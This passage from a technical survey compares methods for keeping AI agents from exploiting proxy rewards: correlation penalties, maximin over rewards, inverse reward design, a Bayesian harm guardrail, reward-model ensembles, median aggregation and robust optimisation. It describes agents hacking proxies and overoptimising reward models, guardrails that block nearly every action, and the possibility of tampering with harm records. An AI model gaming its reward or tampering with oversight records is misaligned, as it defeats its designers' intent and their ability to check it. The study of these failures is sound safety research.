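(average proxy reward) − σ√(1 − ρ²) · √χ²,

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The quantity χ² is the average, over what the agent does, of its frequency divided by the base policy's frequency, minus 1. It becomes large when the agent often does things that the base policy rarely did. In the traffic simulator, the base policy scored −2,280 on the true reward, an unpenalised agent −57,380 and the penalised agent −1,150.

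B is a very good proxy by this standard. Under the doctors' policy, its correlation with R1 is about 0.95, since both are 0 when the doctors do nothing and rise when they treat someone. An agent that maximised B alone would always grow cultures and score 3 on R1, below the doctors' average of 4.93. With the penalty, the agent treats the sick about 91% of the time, grows cultures the other 9%, and averages 9.37 on R1.

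### Worst cases over correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, propose a maximin rule. Their agent considers every reward that, under the base policy, has correlation ρ with the proxy and a fixed average and standard deviation. It chooses the policy whose lowest score across those rewards is highest. Fixing the average and standard deviation sets each reward's zero point and unit relative to the base policy's behaviour, so nobody has to decide how to convert between the units of different rewards, such as how many cells count as much as one mind.

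If the designers use R1 as the proxy and set ρ to its correlation with B, exactly two rewards meet the conditions, because there are only three acts. One is B. The other is a mirror image of B, in which cultures score about as badly as they score well in B.

| Reward, rescaled | Do nothing | Treat the sick | Grow cell cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: bodies (the proxy) | −0.99 | 1.02 | −0.39 |
| B: cells | −0.98 | 0.94 | 2.87 |
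| Mirror image of B | −0.89 | 0.98 | −3.60 |

Treating the sick has a worst score of 0.94 and growing cultures has a worst score of −3.60, so the agent treats the sick. If it can randomise, it grows cultures about 0.6% of the time. B is in the candidate set but has almost no influence on the agent's choice. Correlation under ordinary behaviour allows the value of a rare act to be either high or low, so for a reward that assigns cultures a very high value, there is another that assigns them a very low one. A designer who lists readings by hand would be unlikely to include that opposite reward, and without it nothing offsets B.

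Liu and colleagues compared their rule to the penalty in five simulated tasks. The scores below measure improvement over the base policy in standard deviations, except for true reward in the glucose task, which is in thousands.

| Task | Worst-case score: penalty | Worst-case score: maximin | True reward: penalty | True reward: maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | 16.91 | 12.70 |
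| Pandemic policy | −5,310,000 | −63 | −1.04 | 1.25 |
| Blood glucose | −27.54 | −1.71 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Language model | −1.84 | −0.10 | 8.30 | 5.38 |
| Watering tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 6.28 | 4.56 |

Maximin has the better worst case in every task, as it was trained to, but it does worse on the true reward in three of the five.

The result also depends on ρ, and Liu and colleagues have no principled method for choosing it. In the traffic task, the base policy's true reward is −1,004 in the original units. Training with ρ at 0.3 or 0.4 improves this to about −750 or −733, but training with ρ at 0.2 or 0.5 makes it worse, at −1,313 or −1,034. They suggest estimating ρ from a sample of ordinary cases for which somebody has supplied the true reward. For the agent told to protect people, designers could do that by judging everyday medical decisions, without having to think of B.

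They also tried limiting the set to weighted sums of known features, to keep out implausible rewards. This restriction can also exclude the correct reward. When the test included features the designers had left out, the restricted agent's worst-case score fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in the traffic task and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic task.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to a language model that writes several responses and submits the one with the highest reward. Its method subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that is unusual for that model, because the reward is reliable only for typical responses.

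Methods that rely on a base policy treat all unfamiliar actions alike. If the doctors never perform an action, correlation places no limit on how bad it might be, and a quantilizer gives it zero probability. Excluding such actions stops the agent from converting everything into cells, but also from trying a cure that no doctor has used.

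## Experiments on worst-case choice and on discarding extremes

Researchers have tested parts of this mechanism, but not goal translation itself. In their experiments, an agent may be unsure which reward its designer meant, which actions are dangerous or which data to trust, but it never has to translate a goal from one world model to another. The results can still show whether a worst-case rule lets one candidate decide the outcome, and what happens when designers discard the extreme cases.

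### A robot that avoids lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), an early test of caution over possible goals, treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. The tests use Lavaland, a grid in which the robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer chooses a reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then runs on maps where 5% of the squares are lava, which the designer never considered.

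The robot gives a probability to each possible reward. A reward is a list of weights, w, one for each feature of a square, such as being grass. If φ̃ stands for the average feature totals of the routes that the written reward produces on the training map, then

P(w | written reward) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w).

P(w) is the robot's initial credence in w, and β measures how skilled the robot assumes the designer is. Z(w) adjusts for how well other rewards the designer could have written would have done according to w. So a reward gains credence if the behaviour that the designer's reward produced in training scores well on it. Since the training map has no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect this calculation. If the robot initially found a heavy penalty for lava as credible as a large bonus for it, it still does afterwards.

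The robot next draws a sample of rewards from these probabilities and plans for the worst of them. It can score a whole route by the lowest total that any sampled reward gives it, or it can take the lowest reward for each step separately and add those up. Suppose a route crosses one square of marsh and one of sand, both new to the robot. One sampled reward gives the marsh −5 and the sand +5, and another gives the reverse. The route's total is 0 under both rewards, so its worst total is also 0. Scored step by step, the route gets −10, which is lower than its total under either reward.

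The step-by-step rule was much more reliable in the tests. The researchers suspected this was because the robot had only a limited sample of rewards. The whole-route rule needs a single sampled reward that reflects the danger of every terrain, whereas the step-by-step rule needs only one reward for each terrain that reflects its danger. One reward is therefore enough to keep the robot off a terrain, much as B alone can stop the agent from treating the sick, but here the designers want that effect.

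The cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that maximised the written reward. In one version of the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. Two harder versions replaced the terrain labels with 50 noisy measurements of each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and targets, and so could label lava as a target.

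The zero point of the features affects the robot's worst-case plan, as with B's scores, but not its probabilities. The researchers tried three ways of fixing the zero point.

| What scores zero | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| The starting square | Stays where it is when very unsure |
| The average features seen in training | Tries to repeat what it would have done in training |
| A benchmark based on all the available routes | Prefers routes that compare well with the alternatives on every reward |

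The second worked best, which the researchers attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expected the best choice to vary by situation.

They also admitted that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Avoidance counts as success in Lavaland because the one new thing there is harmful. If gold replaced the lava, the same sample of rewards and the same plan would count as a failure. The experiment shows that one unfavourable reward can control the robot's route, but not that the robot can tell whether that reward is sensible. The researchers thought the robot would need to ask its designer more questions to solve this.

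Liampas (2023) built a robot that does this in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The robot moves around grids of 12 by 12 squares and asks which of several rewards works best on each map in a batch. A program with access to the true reward answered in place of a person. With four batches of five maps, the robot identified the true reward after six questions. An earlier method that used only one map came close after about 50 questions but never identified the reward exactly.

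The robot planned cautiously until it knew the reward. Liampas compared two ways of scoring each square, by its lowest reward across 10 or 100 sampled rewards, or by its average reward minus a multiple of the variance. Subtracting the variance once gave the best results. With 100 samples, or with the variance multiplied by 100, the robot tended to stay near its starting square, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". Caution no longer hurt the robot's performance once the answers had made it nearly sure of the reward. That is encouraging for cases where a designer's answers can distinguish between two readings, though real designers would answer less reliably than the program did.

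A variance penalty can also lead to a bad choice without any absurd reading. Suppose the agent told to protect people gives B a credence of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between R1 and R2. If it subtracts the variance once, treatment scores 7.93 and the cultures 3.00, so it treats the sick. If it subtracts 100 times the variance, treatment scores about −97 and the cultures 2.90, so it grows cultures. Removing B would not change this choice, because nearly all of treatment's variance comes from R1 and R2, as it did in the shortcut for the soft minimum.

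### A guardrail with a plausibility threshold

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested a plausibility threshold in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They proposed a guardrail, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail has many theories of how the world works, and each theory gives the action a probability of causing harm. The guardrail blocks the action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts this probability above a limit, C.

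To decide which theories are plausible enough, the guardrail ranks them by credence. It keeps a theory if its credence is at least α times the combined credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. A lower α keeps more theories. With credences of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, the guardrail always keeps the first theory, keeps the second if α is at most 0.375, and keeps the third if α is at most 0.04. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial credence in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm.

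In the experiment, an agent repeatedly pulls one of ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each pull adds random noise to the reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The levers with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. A game lasts at most 25 pulls and stops early if the guardrail blocks every lever.

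| Threshold α | Levers blocked | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Few | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths cut too many games short |
| In between | Some | Similar to averaging over the theories | Similar to averaging over the theories |
| Near 0 | Almost all | Few | Low |

These results come from 10,000 games. Lowering α reduced deaths, but the guardrail then blocked so many actions that the agent earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail sometimes led to more deaths and less reward than a simpler one that averaged the harm estimates, weighted by credence, and sometimes to fewer deaths and more reward. At high α, it usually underestimated the risk of levers whose true chance of exploding was 50%.

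The number of theories explains much of this. Each of ten features may or may not give reward, which makes 1,024 theories, and the agent starts with equal credence in each. The guardrail initially keeps about 1/α theories, so when α is 0.1 it keeps ten, chosen by its tie-breaking rule. For the theorem to give 90% confidence, α must be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001, and the guardrail then starts with all 1,024. Under one of these theories, every feature gives reward and most levers are quite likely to explode. So a theory with less than a thousandth of the agent's credence can block most of the levers before the agent has pulled any.

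The number of deaths also depends on the limit C. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when C was 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

In this game, every pull is evidence about which features bring reward, so absurd theories lose credence if the guardrail allows enough pulls. Bengio and colleagues also describe a case where this does not happen. One theory is that a certain signal means harm has occurred, and another is that it means somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their credences never changes. With a low enough α, the guardrail keeps both, and it could block an attempt to tamper with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harmful. This case is much closer to uncertainty about a goal than the lever game is,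 but the experiment did not include it.

They list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may keep classifying harmless actions as harmful however much data the agent collects. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. B may persist in the same way, but a mentor who treats the sick does not refute it.

### Groups of learned rewards

Developers often train a language model using a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. If this training goes too far, the predicted scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which is known as overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining five reward models would prevent this. A larger reward model stood in for the human judges. In some runs they reversed 25% of its preferences,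 because people disagree about that often.

The researchers combined the five reward models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and submitted the one with the highest combined score. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance term prevented overoptimisation whether or not the preferences were accurate, but the plain average failed to prevent it when a quarter of them were wrong. All three rules did better than single reward models, by up to about 30% with accurate preferences and 75% when a quarter were wrong.

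A second test used the combined score as the reward for further training. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger to eliminate it, which noticeably reduced performance.

One faulty member could control the outcome when the scores were averaged, because a reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise that answer above the others. Using the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, but it also lets any member that underrates a good answer block it. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that such a conservative rule can reduce performance, though in their tests it always did at least as well as a single reward model. This result is weak evidence about B, because the five members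 were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. None of them was likely to be as far from the rest as B is from R1 and R2.

Both cautious rules remained in use afterwards, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes them as the more effective ways to combine reward models. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026), however, constructs a case in which the minimum fails. One classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, while a second gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The minimum takes the lower probability for each answer, 0.01 for the right one and 0.1 for the wrong one. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give the wrong answer about 91%. The second classifier also controls the result under a plain average, but the wrong answer then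 gets only 54.5%.

This need not happen often in practice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared six ways of using five AI judges' scores to select answers, including taking the minimum score. With all five judges, none of the other rules selected clearly better or worse answers than the average. So no harsh judge visibly made the minimum's selections worse, but using the minimum had no visible benefit either. The minimum also overstated the quality of the answers it selected by more than the average did.

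The opposite mistake, trusting the highest score, can lead to bad choices. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a planner that uses several learned models to predict how well each plan will go. When it judged plans by their highest predicted score, it favoured plans that one model scored highly but that failed in practice. On a simulated four-legged robot, the planner did much better when it used the minimum score while improving its plans and the median to evaluate them.

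The median ignores how far out the extreme scores are. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), five AI jurors rate how harmful a piece of medical advice is. If four jurors give 0.1 and one gives 0.6, the average is 0.2 but the median is 0.1. The paper goes too far in claiming that, with two unreliable jurors, the median of all five scores equals the median of the three reliable scores. If the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and both unreliable jurors give 0.9, the overall median is 0.3, while the median of the reliable scores is 0.2. The overall median does stay within the range of the reliable scores.

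*Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) tested this property on robots whose controllers predict several actions ahead. Each moment therefore has several earlier predictions, which the controller usually averages. The experimenters corrupted some of them. In 53,704 time steps with few enough corrupt predictions for the guarantee to apply, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the average left it 81% to 93% of the time. On one task, averaging succeeded in 60% of attempts, and the median and similar rules raised this by at least 28 percentage points.

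For the agent told to protect people, using the median seems to work very well at first. In the original table, treatment's median score is 8 and the cultures' is 3. No change to B's scores, however large, could reverse the choice of treatment, because its median would stay between 8 and 10 and the cultures' would stay at 3. Lotteries weaken this protection slightly, because an agent that can randomise would add about a nine-in-a-million chance of converting everything to raise its median expected score from 8 to almost 10.

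The larger problem is that the median depends on how many variants of each reading the designers list. If they list B as three variants, treatment's median falls to 1 and the cultures' to 2, so the agent grows cultures. Weighting the readings by credence would prevent that. But with credences of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, R1 has more than half the weight, so the weighted median is always R1's score. The agent would then prefer mindless life support to treatment by 12 to 10. The robots' clean predictions were all estimates of the same movement, so ignoring the outliers among them did little harm. R1 and R2, by contrast, are rival accounts of the goal, and with these credences the median picks the one with the higher credence.

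### Training on the worst-off examples

Machine learning has a similar problem with the examples in its training data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, so a model can do well overall while failing a small group of people. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the loss on the worst-off part of the data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) shows how this corresponds to maximin expected utility, with the set of probability distributions built from the data.

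Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* that a few bad examples can dominate such training. They used two forms of DRO, CVaR (conditional value at risk) and χ²-DRO. CVaR averages the loss over the highest-loss examples, up to a chosen fraction of the data. χ²-DRO shifts weight towards high-loss examples more gradually.

Their first dataset, COMPAS, has 5,049 training records of defendants, and the task is to predict whether each person will reoffend within two years. Both forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records it fitted worst, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 records, DRO became stable and accurate.

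That alone would not prove the removed records were errors, since some might describe real people whom the model served badly. So the researchers also reversed 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. This barely affected ordinary training but made DRO inaccurate and unstable again. The reversed labels were certainly wrong, so this is better evidence that errors caused DRO's poor performance.

Their remedy is to discard a small fraction of the highest-loss examples at each training step and apply DRO to the rest. They also tested it on CelebA, where a model judges whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and on CivilComments, where it identifies abusive online comments. The table gives the accuracy for the group of people or comments where accuracy was lowest.

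| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with discarding | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.83% | 68.22% | 69.11% (drops 20%) | 67.32% | 69.22% (drops 20%) |
| CelebA | 53.94% | 66.44% | 72.17% (drops 0.5%) | 67.76% | 68.33% (drops 1%) |
| CivilComments | 64.62% | 63.90% | 68.00% (drops 1%) | 65.55% | 67.19% (drops 1%) |

Discarding extremes helped in every case. On CelebA, it improved CVaR by almost six points and χ²-DRO by about half a point, though the smaller gain is well within the margin of error. On COMPAS, the best method beat ordinary training by only 0.4 points. Discarding also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy during training fell from about 21 points to 17, although it was only about 9 for ordinary training.

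On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as the researchers discarded a larger fraction of the data, with the best result at 0.5%. The smallest group in that dataset is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or about 0.85%. Discarding 1% could therefore remove all of them if the model performed worst on them.

The figures in the table also depend on group labels. The researchers kept the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR with discarding fell from 72.17% to 45.39% on CelebA, slightly below the 45.83% for ordinary training chosen in the same way. They tried two other ways to choose without group labels, and neither was satisfactory.

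### Corrupted examples and neglected minorities

A high loss shows only that the model fits an example badly. The example may be wrong, or the model may do badly on a kind of person who is rare in its training data. Zhai and colleagues used this ambiguity to prove that no method using only the contaminated data can always succeed.

Their construction can be illustrated with medical records. Suppose that 5 in every 100 records look odd. One diagnostic model has a loss of 20 on the odd records and 0 on the others, while a second has a loss of 5 on every record. The designers judge a model by its average loss on the worst tenth of patients. If the odd records describe real patients, this average loss is 10 for the first model and 5 for the second, so the second is better by 5. If the odd records are typing errors, the first model has no loss on any real patient and is better by 5. Because the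 data are the same in both cases, whichever model the designers choose will be worse by 5 in one of them.

Discarding the highest-loss 5% assumes that those records are errors. That may be a reasonable assumption if somebody has checked a few of them, but the losses alone don't support it. Similarly, a reading that gives treatment a low score could be absurd, like B, or it could be correct about something the other readings leave out.

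The proof does not rule out useful guarantees, because the unavoidable error shrinks with the share of corrupted data. Zhai and colleagues bound the worst-off group's loss by the larger of two quantities. One is three times the loss that their method minimises. The other is

3σ√(ε / (1 − ε)) / α,

where ε is the fraction discarded, which must be at least the corrupted share, α is the smallest group's share of the population, and σ limits the typical size of the loss. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.1, this second quantity is about 3σ. The bound is therefore loose, and it gets looser as the group to be protected gets smaller.

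Another line of work uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data must move to turn one distribution into another. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) point out that corrupted data can make the standard method's excess loss infinite in some simple prediction problems. They change the distance to ignore the small share of the data that would have to move farthest, and they prove limits on the remaining loss.

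Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) criticise both remedies in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*. They note that the guarantee for discarding covers the best possible solution, and that nobody has proved that the training procedure finds it. They object to the modified distance because, when the data shift very little after training, the method's worst case keeps the highest-loss examples and drops the easiest ones, so the outliers remain.

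Their own approach separates errors in the training data from changes that happen afterwards. For the linear models they study, the worst case over later changes has a simple form:

average loss on the clean data + ρζ‖w‖.

Here ρ is how far the data may shift, ζ is how steeply the loss can rise, and ‖w‖ is the size of the model's weights. No adversary is left to put extra weight on the outliers. The clean average still has to be estimated from corrupted data, using methods that limit how far any small group of examples can move an average. The resulting error is at most proportional to √ε, where ε is the corrupted share of the data, so cutting that share to a quarter halves the bound. The method assumes that the clean data are not too widely spread, and it doesn't have to decide which examples are errors.

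Other researchers have continued to filter the data or narrow the worst case. Bariletto and colleagues add a step that leaves out observations the model fits poorly, which again raises the difficulty with the odd medical records. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let the adversary use a distribution only if it raises no available decision's expected loss more than a fixed margin above an estimate from the data. The margin can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data allows a margin about a tenth as large. The method extends to corrupted data if the designers can estimate each decision's loss with a known limit on the error.

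A similar margin for readings would keep B's score for treatment from falling far below a trusted estimate, but the designers would first need that estimate. The theorems on corrupted data also assume that most of the data are sound, and Li and colleagues require the corrupted share to be below a half. A list of readings carries no such guarantee, because the share of absurd readings depends on who wrote the list and whether they counted B once or fifty times.
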